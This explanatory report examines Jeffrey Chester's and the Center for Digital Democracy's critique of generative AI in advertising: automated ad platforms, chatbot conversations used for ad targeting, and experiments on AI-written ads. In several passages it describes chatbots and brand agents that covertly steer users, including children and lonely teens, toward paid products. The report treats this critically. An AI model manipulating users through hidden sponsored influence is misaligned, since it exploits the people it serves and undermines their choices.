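# Jeffrey Chester's critique of generative AI in advertising and marketing

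## Who is Jeffrey Chester, and how do the advertising systems he criticizes work?

Jeffrey Chester is an American consumer advocate and the executive director of the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), a small Washington nonprofit that campaigns on digital privacy and marketing. Since 2023 he has criticized how Google, Meta, Amazon, retailers and advertising agencies use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video. He mainly argues that generative AI leads these companies to track people more closely and gives them stronger ways to influence what people buy. He wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to stop them.

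Chester opposes what he calls "commercial surveillance", the collection and analysis of data about people for profit. Both the practice and his opposition to it long predate generative AI. In *Trump's TikTok Deal Would Further Entrench Big Tech Surveillance* (2025), an opinion article on the sale of TikTok's American operation, he wrote that generative AI is "accelerating the capabilities of the commercial surveillance model".

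### Career and method

Chester came to advertising criticism from the media-reform movement. *Our Staff*, from the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD), describes him as a former investigative reporter, filmmaker and "Jungian-oriented psychotherapist" who in the 1980s co-directed the campaign for the Independent Television Service, which Congress created for public television. In the early 1990s he and Kathryn Montgomery, a media scholar, founded the Center for Media Education (CME), CDD's forerunner. As businesses planned for the internet, Chester complained in a press report, archived online by Elon University, that communications companies were selling the public a data highway that would be "little more than a virtual electronic shopping mall". He recalls that CME was one of very few groups in Washington to oppose using data tracking to target ads.

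Chester described an early CME success in *Media By the People*, a fall 2011 interview. CME published a study of broadcasters who were passing off *The Jetsons* and *The Flintstones* as educational programs. The study made the front page of the *New York Times*, and after several years of pressure the Federal Communications Commission required at least three hours a week of programming designed to educate children. CME had asked for ten hours, he said, knowing that the industry would bargain the number down.

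The children's privacy campaign followed much the same pattern of study, publicity and petition. In 1996 CME released *Web of Deception*, a report on marketing to children online. In the Los Angeles Times' *Internet Marketing to Kids Is Seen as a Web of Deceit*, the group charged that Kellogg, Nabisco and Frito Lay had built children's areas on the web that were little more than advertisements. Some sites asked children as young as four for detailed information before letting them in. That May CME petitioned the FTC over KidsCom, a website for children aged 4 to 15. KidsCom asked visitors for their names, birth dates, addresses and product preferences. It also offered them rewards for filling in a survey but did not disclose that the answers would also be used for marketing.

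FTC staff replied to Montgomery and Chester fourteen months later, in a letter headed *Petition Requesting Investigation of, and Enforcement Action Against SpectraCom, Inc* (1997). The FTC announced that the staff had found some of KidsCom's practices probably deceptive or unfair, but had recommended no enforcement action, mainly because the site had already changed its conduct. The staff also set out general principles, including that a site should obtain a parent's consent before sharing a child's identifiable information with anyone else.

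Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) the next year. It covers children under 13 and gives parents a say in what commercial websites collect from those children. Accounts differ on how much credit Chester deserves. In a September 2026 filing, *CDD Tells Trump FTC to Regulate Commercial Surveillance Pricing* (2026), he called his organization "largely responsible" for the law. In her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *An Examination of Children's Privacy*, Montgomery (2010) also claimed a leadership role, but she named partners, including the country's main associations of pediatricians, teachers and parents. She credited an FTC study of websites for crucial evidence and described working with advertising trade groups on the text, whereas Chester remembers the online industry and the Clinton administration as opponents. Both accounts may be accurate for different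 stages of the three-year campaign.

Chester told Eggerton in *The Five Spot*, an interview for a broadcasting trade magazine, that he had hoped COPPA would lead to protections for everyone. He said Americans still lose any real consumer privacy protection when they turn 13, and much of his later work tries to close that gap. CDD succeeded CME in the early 2000s, with Chester in charge. Montgomery is now its research director, and Katharina Kopp, who worked on COPPA at CME in the 1990s, is Chester's deputy.

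Chester's method has changed little over these years. He reads what the advertising industry tells its customers and investors, and files it with regulators. TV Technology's *Is ITV the Next I-Spy?* reported that an early CDD study of interactive television drew on technology blueprints, business plans, companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission and trade publications. The September 2026 filing to the FTC applies the same method to retail media, the advertising that retailers sell using their own data about what customers buy. Chester quotes the discount chain Dollar General offering marketers "100 million reachable shoppers", and the supermarket company Kroger promoting personalized offers that "drive more trips and bigger baskets".

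Documents like these are good evidence of what a company sells and how it wants buyers to see the product, but much weaker evidence that the product works, because sales departments have good reason to exaggerate. Chester also sometimes reads a lot into them. United Airlines' advertising business tells marketers that 85% of travelers make unplanned purchases on a trip. Chester's filing describes this as exploiting "various psychological vulnerabilities", although unplanned purchases also include ordinary ones, such as a sandwich at the gate.

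Chester does not object to all advertising. In an older interview, Digiday's *Why Jeff Chester Thinks the Online Ad Industry Stinks at Privacy*, he accepted that brands need to measure whether their ads work, and he distinguished between using data to sell a handbag and using it to sell a loan. His condition was that companies ask for people's consent before collecting their data.

### How an automated campaign runs

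Advertisers on the large platforms used to make most campaign choices by hand. Meta's *Advantage+ Shopping Campaigns*, a guide for software developers from 2024 or earlier, shows how much of this work was already automated. In a manual campaign, advertisers had seven ways to define the audience and could test up to 50 combinations of ad creative (an ad's words, images, sound and video). In the automated version, they needed to enter only one targeting input, a country, and could test up to 150 combinations.

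Two kinds of AI now do this work. Predictive machine learning estimates how likely an event is, such as a particular person clicking on a particular ad. Generative AI makes all or part of the ad. In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, CDD's report on AI marketing to young people, Kopp (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that machine learning has been in development for roughly eight decades. The distinction matters for judging Chester's critique because predictive systems do much of what he attributes to generative AI, and were doing it before generative AI was introduced.

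In Performance Max, Google's most automated type of campaign, the advertiser supplies a goal such as online sales, a budget, and usually some text, images and video. The advertiser can also set a target, either a cost per sale or a return on each dollar of advertising. Google's AI then handles bidding, budget, audiences and ad content across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and the company's other channels, according to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*. A retailer that has given Google a product list need not provide any text, images or video, because Google can generate the ads.

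Meta's equivalent is Advantage+, a family of tools for Facebook and Instagram. In *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales and App*, written for outside developers, Mahon (2025) listed the three automatic features that put a campaign fully in Advantage+ mode. They divide the budget, find the audience and choose the placements, or where the ad appears. Meta was then folding the separate Advantage+ shopping product into its ordinary campaign setup, so that any sales campaign could use this automation.

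Generative AI then helps produce different versions of the ad. Performance Max writes headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's website and existing ads, and it can produce extra videos. The March 2026 version of *About Performance Max campaigns* also described generative tools that turn the advertiser's materials into new images and videos. Advertisers can switch on AI Max, a set of features, in an ordinary search campaign. According to Google, AI Max looks for relevant searches beyond the keywords the advertiser chose, writes ad text to fit the particular search, and sends the person to whichever page of the advertiser's site it predicts will perform best. Two people who search for different things can therefore see different wording from the same campaign, none of it written by the advertiser's employees.

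AI Max left its test phase in April 2026, according to Google's *AI Max for Search Campaigns*. That spring Google also announced AI Brief, which lets advertisers instruct the system in plain language. Advertisers can use it to fit a message to a kind of person, as in the sample instruction "for people who are health conscious, highlight our clean products" from Google's *AI Max Turns 1 with new ways to steer performance*. The feature also gives advertisers back some control, including previews of sample ads.

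Meta's *Advantage+ Creative* describes a tool that makes several versions of an ad, predicts which one each person is most likely to respond to, and shows them that one. The tool may use generative AI to make the versions, or it may only rearrange parts the advertiser supplied.

The third stage, delivery optimization, also relies on prediction. Software decides who sees an ad and learns from the results. For each auctioned ad slot, Google's system estimates how likely showing the ad is to produce a conversion (the result the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up) and bids accordingly. Meta's systems must rank thousands of ads within milliseconds, according to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026).

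The most powerful model in Meta's advertising system is the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM. The name is misleading, because the company's long technical description (Meta, 2025) presents GEM as a model that predicts how people will respond to ads and doesn't mention it writing or drawing any. The word "generative" seems to refer to its design, which borrows from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Meta trains GEM on the content of ads and on what people do with both ads and ordinary posts. The input consists of fixed descriptions, such as a person's age and location or an ad's format, and sequences of up to thousands of clicks, views and other actions. Meta then transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller, faster models that choose which ads to show on Facebook and Instagram.

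Meta reported that GEM raised conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025. On Instagram, that is five extra purchases or sign-ups for every hundred, a small gain for any one advertiser but a large one across a company of Meta's size. Meta has kept investing in GEM, and reported in *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) that the computation used to train it rose fourfold in twelve months.

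Generative and predictive AI reinforce each other. Generative tools give the predictive models more versions of an ad to choose from, and producing those versions becomes more worthwhile as the models improve. When describing an earlier part of its ad-selection system, Meta (2024) expected generative tools to significantly increase the number of ads in its systems.

In the last stage, the companies use the results to adjust the next round of ads. Google moves the budget toward the placements that perform best and tells the advertiser which images and headlines did well. Meta continuously retrains its large models and uses the most recent outcomes to correct the smaller ones.

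By CDD's description, Amazon fits the same pattern. Kopp lists it with Meta, Google and TikTok as companies whose advertisers set a business objective while AI handles "virtually every other decision". This is slightly overstated for Google at least, since its advertisers can still exclude keywords, brands and web pages. Amazon also sells prediction tools to other retailers through AWS, its cloud-computing business. Chester's September 2026 filing quotes the company's description of an "AI-Powered Audience and Prediction Engine" that sorts shoppers by life stage, readiness to buy and likelihood of switching brands. This is also predictive machine learning, and the passage he quotes does not describe generating ads.

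### An invented example with two groups

A calculation with invented numbers shows how delivery optimization can select an audience that no advertiser asked for. An online shop spends $100 a day on ads that cost one cent each, which buys 10,000 ads. Its potential customers fall into two groups of equal size, A and B. An ad has a 1% chance of producing a sale when shown to someone in group A and a 2% chance when shown to someone in group B. The shop asks for as many sales as possible and states no preference between the groups. The software splits the first day's budget evenly between them, then divides each later day's budget in proportion to each group's sales the day before.

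| Day | Ads shown to A | Ads shown to B | Sales to A | Sales to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 3,333 | 6,667 | 33 | 133 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20 | 160 |
| 4 | 1,111 | 8,889 | 11 | 178 |
| 5 | 588 | 9,412 | 6 | 188 |

Group B buys twice as often per ad, and the software keeps showing it more ads as a result, so the ratio of B's ads to A's doubles every day, from 1:1 to 2:1 to 4:1 and so on. By the eighth day, group A sees about 78 of the 10,000 ads. The shop has no reason to complain, since its daily sales have climbed from 150 toward a ceiling of 200, but it never chose group B and may not know the group exists. The software can favor group B without a label for it, because people in B tend to share some habit, such as the videos they watch, that the model has linked to buying.

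Telling the system to prefer group A would not necessarily help, because in Performance Max the advertiser's chosen audience is only a suggestion. Google says in *About audience signals for Performance Max campaigns* that ads may also go to people outside that audience who have "a strong likelihood of converting".

Real campaigns are more complicated because the software scores individuals, people tire of an ad after seeing it several times, and auctions set the prices. Price can cancel the drift. If ads to group B cost two cents each, $50 would buy 50 sales in either group and the split would stay even.

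The example so far involves no generative AI and would run the same way with a single ad written by a person. If a generative tool had produced a second version on the first day, and that version had sold to group A at 2%, the money would have stayed evenly divided and each group would have kept seeing the wording that worked on it. Prediction alone lets the system find the people who respond to an ad, but when a generative tool can produce versions cheaply, the system can also search for the ad that a given person responds to. The part of Chester's complaint that is specific to generative AI concerns this search for the right ad.

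### The 2023 paper on Meta and teenagers

Chester was already criticizing Advantage+ in May 2023, when he published *Meta's Virtual Reality-based Marketing Apparatus Poses Risks to Teens and Others*. He was responding to Meta's decision to open Horizon Worlds, its virtual-reality social platform, to teenagers. Most of the paper concerns "immersive" advertising, such as ads that let people try on a product through their phone's camera, and how it is measured. Meta could tell advertisers how long people spent looking at such an effect, how many tapped to open it and how many shared it. Chester argued that regulators should examine how these techniques affect young people, and that some goals advertisers could set, such as clicks on a link, were inappropriate for a teenage audience.

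Chester devoted one paragraph to Meta's Advantage+ shopping campaigns. According to a description he quoted, the software at the time combined people new to a brand with people who had already shown interest in it, selected among many variations of the ad, and prioritized the ones that performed best. He accurately called this "machine learning/AI" and asked regulators to look into how Meta used it on families.

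According to Chester, Meta says it does not use Advantage+ to target teens. He replies that the company still uses it for "Gen Z" audiences, but this does not show that Meta's statement is false. Generation Z usually means people born from 1997 to 2012, who were between about 10 and 26 years old in May 2023, so an advertiser could run a Gen Z campaign that reached only adults. Ads could also have reached teenagers without anyone targeting them, just as the shop's money reached group B, unless Meta barred the software from showing those ads to minors. Settling the question would require figures on the ages of the people who saw the ads, which Chester's paper does not include.

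## Does generative AI increase the tracking of consumers, as Chester argues?

Chester claims that generative AI deepens a data economy that companies had already built. The evidence is strongest for chatbots, which have given Meta a kind of personal data it did not have before. It is weaker for television and retail, where most of the tracking he documents uses older technology. CDD's own 2026 report also complicates the claim by describing AI that can choose an ad for a person without keeping a record of them.

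### Television, supermarkets and TikTok

Chester's early articles on the subject barely mention generative AI. He wrote *Profits, Privacy and the Hollywood Strike* in 2023, during the actors' and writers' strikes, and argued that the studios expected their future profits to come from data about viewers and that the unions deserved a share. NBCUniversal was telling advertisers that it had "200 million unique person-level NBCU IDs" covering 80 million households. Disney offered 1,800 ready-made audience segments, built from 100,000 attributes, and said it could reach 235 million devices in 110 million households. Chester gives AI one short paragraph, where he predicts that the technology, already central to advertising, will spread into the programs themselves.

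These figures are the companies' own sales claims, and some are hard to take literally. NBCUniversal's figure works out to 2.5 IDs per household, about the average size of an American household. If each ID stood for a different person, the company would have identified nearly everyone in those homes, including small children. Some of the IDs may well be duplicates or guesses.

A similar article deals with the proposed merger of the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons. CDD's copy has no byline or date, but the writer calls CDD "my organization" and is almost certainly Chester. He wrote it while the FTC was still reviewing the deal, which the agency sued to block in February 2024. Advertisers were losing third-party cookies, which let outside companies follow a person across websites. They turned to "first-party data", which a business collects from its own customers, who retailers say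 have agreed to share it. Kroger's data subsidiary boasted of data from 62 million households and more than two billion transactions, and Albertsons promised advertisers over 100 million consumers. Chester wanted the FTC to make the combination of these data operations central to its case. He mentions AI only in passing, among the tools that Disney brought to its partnership with Kroger.

Generative AI has a larger role in *How TV Watches Us*, an October 2024 report by Chester and Montgomery on connected TV, which is television delivered over the internet. Companies in this business use identity graphs, databases that link the devices, accounts and behavior of one person or household. Many TV sets also contain content-recognition software, which identifies what is on the screen. Chester and Montgomery add that generative AI lets marketers produce "hypertargeted variations" of an ad for individual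 viewers.

In this account, generative AI mostly uses data that other technology has already collected. It could still give companies a reason to collect more, since a thousand versions of an ad are of little use if the seller can't tell viewers apart. But identity graphs and smart TV monitoring came before generative AI was widely used in advertising. Chester listed both in a filing to the FTC in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The same filing showed advertisers targeting people by supposed medical condition, with audience segments such as "ADHD", "Pregnancy" and "Lung Cancer".

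In an October 2025 article about TikTok, Chester wrote that generative AI was driving digital media to "gather and analyze even more information on us". He traced this to the internet's "original sin", which in his view was letting platforms, advertisers and data brokers build it around the interests of marketers. Industry lobbyists defeated limits on data collection in the 1990s, and the United States still has no federal consumer privacy law. Companies therefore face few rules about what they may feed into generative AI.

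The history is a plausible reason to expect more tracking, but the article has little direct evidence of it. Chester's main AI example is Oracle, the software company that was to oversee TikTok's American algorithm. He quotes its offer to combine "online, offline and third-party data with AI and machine learning". That phrase could describe ordinary predictive software. Oracle had also wound down its advertising business in 2024, as Kopp notes in a footnote to CDD's later report.

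### Conversations as advertising data

Meta supplied much better evidence that same month. On October 1, it announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the ads and posts they see (Meta, 2025). In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI. The chatbot was built into Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses (Roytburg, 2025).

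Users can opt out of very little of this tracking. MacRumors (2025) reported that they can limit ads on particular topics or block individual advertisers, but can keep their conversations out of ad targeting only by not using Meta's AI. Meta says it does not show ads based on conversations about health, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership, but this list does not include debt, divorce or loneliness. WhatsApp chats with the AI do not affect what people see elsewhere unless they have linked their WhatsApp account to their other Meta accounts. iGeeksBlog's *Meta Will Use Your AI Chats To Sell Ads* reported that Meta had left out the European Union, the UK and South Korea for the time being because of their privacy laws, which suggests that regulation can limit this kind of tracking.

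The October announcement did not mention minors. According to CDD's August 2026 press release, Meta says it does not apply the practice to users it knows to be under 18, and that it targets ads to them only by age and location. The exception does not cover a 15-year-old who signed up with a false birth date, unless Meta notices. Kopp reports that Meta tries to estimate ages from behavior, but CDD objects that nobody outside the company can check how well this works.

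*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compares the new version of Meta's privacy policy with the old. The new version lets Meta collect what people ask the AI, what the AI answers, the feedback people give, and what other users tell the AI about them. Meta also removed its explanation of what information it uses to choose which ads a person sees.

Meta presents conversations with its chatbot as one more signal, no different from liking a page about hiking. Kopp disagrees, and she has the better argument. A like records one choice, whereas a chatbot asks follow-up questions and may remember the answers. She argues that people talk to it as they would to a friend and tell it things they would not type into a search box. These conversations would not exist without generative AI, so Meta's use of them adds to what it knows about people and is the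 clearest support for Chester's claim.

In June 2026, Meta announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) that the purchases and other activity that outside businesses report to it would now shape its AI's responses and people's feeds, as well as ads. The company said this involved no new data, but it dropped a setting that let people disconnect this activity from their accounts. People can still tell Meta not to use the activity for personalization, but Gangwar (2026) noted in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that this does not stop the collection.

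Meta made a different promise for Muse, the personal agent it launched in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an assistant that works across the apps a person uses every day and learns from their conversations, so it could know far more about someone than Meta AI does. Yet The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reported that Meta had promised nothing people tell Muse will reach its ad systems. Meta hopes to earn its money from subscriptions and a small transaction fee, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*.

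Fried found that some of Muse's privacy protections do not extend to people who use Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app. A month earlier, Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) reported that Meta's privacy policy still let it target ads with any data people shared, except in the Meta AI app's Incognito Mode, where Meta cannot read the chats. If Meta keeps its promise about Muse, conversational AI does not have to supply data for advertising. That fits Chester's broader view, since he blames companies' choice of business model more than the technology.

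OpenAI began showing ads in the free version of ChatGPT in February 2026. CDD says that ad personalization was on by default, and that OpenAI promised not to show ads during the test to users it predicted were under 18. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by late August, ads on the Free and Go plans matched the topic of the current conversation and did not use past chats or ChatGPT's stored memories of the user. OpenAI may have reduced personalization in the meantime, or the two accounts may describe different countries or settings.

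Under the August terms, ChatGPT needs a much shorter user history than Meta does to choose an ad, though a single conversation can still reveal a lot. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI uses a language model to work out what the user wants over several turns and then runs an auction among advertisers. Someone who asks about back pain, then mattresses, then monthly payments reveals more than someone who searches for "mattress". The terms may not last, since Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the advertising rules between March and August.

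Tracking can also begin after an ad has appeared, because advertisers want to know whether it led to a sale. Even an ad that OpenAI chose without using someone's personal history can therefore add to that history. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more measurement tools in October, when ChatGPT was reaching 1.2 billion people a week. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of the announcement, names LiveRamp among the companies that help advertisers send their sales data to OpenAI. LiveRamp's business is linking scattered data to particular people and households. In one early result, WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer from ChatGPT than its benchmark for search ads, a figure that required connecting ChatGPT ads with WeightWatchers sign-ups.

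Generative AI also creates demand for behavioral data to train on. Kopp's example is Roblox, a gaming platform on which about 36% of daily users are under 13. Roblox told shareholders that it generates "over 30,000 years" of human interaction data every day, including voice and movement, and it uses such data to train its generative models. Its use of children's play as training data matters more than the total, which comes to about an hour and three-quarters for each of its 151 million daily users and may simply be the time people spend playing.

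### Inference without stored records

The most original part of Kopp's report contradicts the idea that AI needs ever more data about each person. Companies have traditionally recognized people by exact identifiers, such as an email address, but increasingly they also estimate who someone is. In Kopp's illustration, a system calculates an 83% probability that the person using one device is the same person who used another device last week. A system can also infer which group someone resembles without identifying them, which is known as cohort inference. TikTok shows a new user a generic feed, then infers their interests, and often an age range, from the videos they finish, replay or skip.

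An invented example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose that 20% of an app's users are teenagers, and that teenagers finish a certain kind of video 60% of the time and adults 15%. Among 100 new users, 12 of the 20 teenagers will finish the first such video, and so will 12 of the 80 adults. A new user who finishes it has a 50% chance of being a teenager. If she finishes a second, the chance rises to 80%, and after a third it is 94%, provided each viewing is independent of the others. The app can show her ads that work on teenagers without knowing her name, and can delete its data about her when she leaves.

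To learn the 60% and the 15%, the app still had to record what many other people watched and know or guess their ages. Cohort inference reduces the data a company needs about the newcomer, but it depends on data about other people. Kopp calls the result "information that might be about you", a phrase from the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman. Chester made a similar point about chatbots in August 2026, when he said that "every exchange teaches the system how to sell to the next child". Meta and OpenAI say they exempt minors from some of this advertising, but the mechanism would work equally well on adults.

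For Kopp, the main danger is legal. Privacy laws let people see, correct or delete the records a company holds about them, but these rights are useless if the company made a guess, acted on it and kept no record. She acknowledges that the gap is only partial. California counts inferences as personal information when a company could reasonably link them to a consumer or household, and its law covers identifications that are "more probable than not". The 83% match in her illustration would pass that test, but a guess about an anonymous viewer that is discarded within minutes might not.

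It is hard to say how much advertising works this way. Kopp cites a survey of recommender systems that serve anonymous visitors using only their current session, which shows that the technique exists but not how widely advertisers use it. She also says that large platforms often use both a stored profile and a fresh guess on the same person at once, and that outsiders can rarely tell which records a company keeps.

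Kopp's most important example is weaker than it looks. She writes that Meta rebuilt its ad system to keep predicting what people want as data about individuals became harder to collect. She credits this to "industry analysts", but her footnote cites a marketing agency's advice page on optimizing ads. That page is about Andromeda, which retrieves candidate ads for each person, but her sentence is about GEM, the large prediction model. GEM also learns from long histories of what people have done, which counts against her claim.

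Advertisers did face a shortage of data, however. Apple now makes apps ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps and websites, and Kopp cites an industry figure that only 35% of those asked in mid-2025 agreed. Advertisers responded partly by moving tracking to their servers, where consumers cannot see it. When someone buys shoes online, the shop's server can report the sale directly to Meta, Google or TikTok without using generative AI, and many privacy settings on the buyer's phone or browser cannot block the report.

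The evidence suggests that companies use inference in place of personal records they cannot get, and that inference makes the records they can get more valuable. An unknown user who opens an app without logging in may be tracked less than before, with the company guessing more about them. Meta tracks regular Facebook users more when they talk to Meta AI, and also infers more about them.

### The industry's case for less tracking

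Advertising companies are more hopeful about the technology, arguing that if AI can understand a web page well enough to pick a suitable ad for it, nobody needs to track the reader across the internet. Kopp described this argument in an earlier article on contextual advertising, which means placing ads according to the content beside them. Older systems looked for keywords, while newer ones analyze text, images, sound and even tone. The company Permutive, for example, uses data from consenting users to learn which content a group prefers, then places ads on that content. The industry makes a related argument for "clean rooms", services that let two companies compare customer data without sharing the raw records.

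CDD replies that many of these products use more personal data than their names suggest. Some contextual systems read a visitor's IP address and device details. Uber chooses ads by a passenger's destination and suggests that this counts as contextual advertising. A trip to a restaurant, for example, might bring up an ad for alcohol. Kopp's 2026 report quotes the FTC's finding that most clean rooms "are not privacy preserving" by default. Chester is equally doubtful about first-party data. A shopper may have agreed to a loyalty card, but Kroger and Albertsons both worked with LiveRamp and other firms that connected them to a wide network of data brokers.

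These are good objections to particular products, but they do not apply to an ad targeted only by the content of the page. Kopp objects instead to the influence of such ads. She warns that AI could place ads for weight-loss programs beside articles on dieting and eating disorders, where they could harm a vulnerable reader whom nobody had tracked. She writes that with content analysis this detailed, advertisers "don't need to track users across the web", which concedes the industry's claim that AI can reduce tracking.

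## Do AI-made ads manipulate people, as Chester argues?

Chester's second claim is that advertising made and delivered by AI manipulates people. Experiments show that AI can write ads people prefer and click on, and that it can argue well in conversation. There is much less evidence that it bypasses people's judgment. By CDD's own account, none of the experiments tested children, who are central to its case.

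### Manipulation and ordinary persuasion

Kopp gives the clearest definition of manipulation in CDD's work, which she takes from the scholars Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. Manipulation is hidden influence that undermines a person's power to decide, often by exploiting a weakness she does not notice. Ordinary persuasion is open, as when an ad shows a running shoe and its price, and the reader knows who the advertiser is and can accept or reject the offer. A chatbot would be manipulating a teenager if it detected that she was lonely and recommended a face cream for that reason, without telling her that the maker had paid for the recommendation.

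By this definition, an ad's success doesn't show whether it is honest or manipulative, since either kind can sell well or fail. CDD often conflates effectiveness with manipulation. In a passage on emotional exploitation, for example, Kopp cites experiments in which GPT-4 beat people in debates, which is evidence of skill at arguing.

### *The Persuasion Pipeline*

Kopp's report is dated June 2026, and CDD released it on August 13. It divides AI marketing into six layers. Companies collect data about a young person, predict what she is like, and decide which ads to show her and when. AI then produces the ad, and she sees it in a feed, a game or a chatbot. In the last layer, companies measure what she did and use the result to adjust the first five. Kopp argues that lawmakers should address the whole loop, because a rule about chatbots alone would not cover the data and optimization that shape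 their answers.

She also reviewed AI products from nine companies: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap, xAI, Anthropic and TikTok. She found seven "confirmed or likely" to show ads inside AI chats, to use chats to target ads elsewhere, or both. The seven differ in their practices and in the strength of the evidence. Meta confirms that it uses chats for targeting but shows no ads inside them. Google says it does not use Gemini app chats to show ads, but Kopp counts it among the seven on evidence she rates as medium. TikTok has no standalone chatbot, and only Anthropic has committed to staying free of ads.

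Kopp discloses that she used Anthropic's Claude to find and summarize sources and to draft and revise her text. She says she read every source herself and reviewed every passage. Still, Claude helped write a report that singles out its maker for praise on advertising. Anyone can check Anthropic's public promise, but the certainty ratings involve more judgment, and Kopp could have avoided this concern about them by rating certainty without Claude. The Rose Foundation for Communities and the Environment paid for some of the work.

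Chester advised on the report and summarized it in the press release, the Center for Digital Democracy's *AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* (2026). He said that a teenager using one of these products faces "a model trained on millions of people and optimizing against her as she types", with "no way to see it working".

Chester's description fits some products better than others. A chatbot adjusts each reply to what the user has just typed, but it may not be trying to sell anything. OpenAI puts its ads below ChatGPT's answers, where users can tell the ads from the answers. Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, comes closer to what Chester describes. In late 2025 Walmart began testing paid placements inside Sparky's replies, so a shopper who asks for a good protein powder may hear about a brand that paid for the mention. Snapchat lets brands run chat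 agents that appear among a user's other conversations, with only a light-gray "Ad" label to set them apart. The first, from the credit bureau Experian, steers people who ask about credit scores toward particular loans and cards.

Kopp also argues that emotional exploitation is "built into how the model works". Her evidence is a study in which Anthropic's researchers found 171 internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and can change its behavior. Such patterns might make a chatbot seem warm, and warmth might help it sell. But a model can have them whether or not anyone uses it to sell things. Anthropic is also the only company in her survey that has promised not to carry ads.

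### Do Performance Max and Advantage+ measure susceptibility?

Kopp writes that when Google's Performance Max or Meta's Advantage+ chooses who sees which ad, it in effect carries out a "susceptibility assessment". This is partly right, but the person most likely to buy isn't always the person an ad would influence most. Suppose a shoe shop could reach two people. Ann already has the shoes in her basket and has a 30% chance of buying them without seeing an ad, or 31% if she sees one. Ben has a 1% chance without the ad and 5% with it. Software that looks for the most likely buyer would pick Ann, although the ad would raise Ben's chance of buying by four times as many percentage points.

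Susceptibility is the difference an ad makes, which software that only predicts sales does not measure. Advertisers have long complained of paying to reach people like Ann. In 2025 Meta began offering a setting called incremental attribution, which looks for sales that the ad caused and is much closer to what Kopp describes.

Her claim is stronger when the software chooses between versions of an ad for one person. Ben's chance of buying without an ad is 1% whichever version he would be shown, so the version with the highest predicted sales is also the one that most raises his chance of buying. Generative AI gives the software more versions to choose from. The chosen version may still be fair, such as one that mentions that the shoes come in his unusual size.

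### Food marketing and young children

CDD was writing about food marketing well before generative AI. Its 2021 report *Big Food, Big Tech, and the Global Childhood Obesity Pandemic* described how food and drink brands reach young people through games, influencers and targeted ads. Kopp adds newer cases. Mondelez, which makes Oreo cookies and Milka chocolate, has invested more than $40 million in a generative AI system that it expects to cut the cost of producing marketing content by 30% to 50%. One result is an eight-second Milka video whose background changes with the consumer it targets.

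Changing the scenery behind a chocolate bar hardly undermines anyone's power to decide. Hungry Games, a promotion by the mayonnaise brand Hellmann's, comes closer to doing so. Its software reads a video game player's facial expressions through a webcam and prompts the player to eat. The player may be unaware of the expression that triggered the prompt. But classifying facial expressions does not require generative AI.

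In late 2024, Coca-Cola offered an AI Santa Claus that talked with people about their holiday memories and made each person a branded snow globe. More than a million people used it in three weeks. The terms required users to be at least 13, but Kopp found that Coca-Cola and Microsoft promoted the campaign with accounts of "kids giggling" and of parents recording their children's amazement.

CDD's argument is strong in the Santa case because it does not depend on AI being unusually persuasive. Kopp cites research showing that children under eight generally cannot tell that an ad is trying to persuade them. Many children grasp advertisers' tactics by 10 to 12, but they rarely use that knowledge while watching something entertaining. If a six-year-old talking to Santa does not know that a soft-drink company is selling to her, the influence is hidden from her even with a logo on the screen.

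Kopp also notes that in 2017, Black teenagers in the United States saw 119% more food ads than White teenagers did. That gap predates generative AI, and her examples do not measure whether AI has changed it or how the ads affected what people ate.

### Experiments on ads

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written ads for an invented phone in two studies. The first, with 400 American participants, compared one-line ads by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with human-written ads from earlier research. Some ads were tailored to people who score high on openness to new experiences, and others to people prone to worry. When participants saw all the ads together, 51.1% chose one by AI, which is practically a tie.

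Matching the AI ad to the viewer's personality worked for open participants, who rated their intention to buy at 4.14 on a five-point scale, against 3.69 for the others. It did not work for worriers, who rated the ad meant for them slightly lower than other people did, though the difference could be chance. The result for worriers matters more to Chester's argument because he fears that companies will use AI to exploit weaknesses, and this appeal to anxiety was not effective.

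The second study used newer models and 800 participants, who each chose between a complete AI ad and a human one. Overall, 59.1% preferred the AI ad. The AI ads did best when they appealed to expert authority (63.0%) or to the phone's popularity (62.5%). When the ads pressed people to hurry before the offer ended, preferences were again about even, with 51.5% choosing the AI ad. Participants who liked the AI ads often praised their colors or called them professional, which suggests they were responding to better-looking work.

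Meguellati and colleagues describe the human ads as expert work, but they do not identify who made them when reporting the second study. They also claim that AI ads won even among people who recognized them as AI, but of the 467 participants who correctly picked out the AI ad, 235 had preferred it and 232 had preferred the human one, which is effectively a tie. Nobody bought anything, and each person saw the ads only once.

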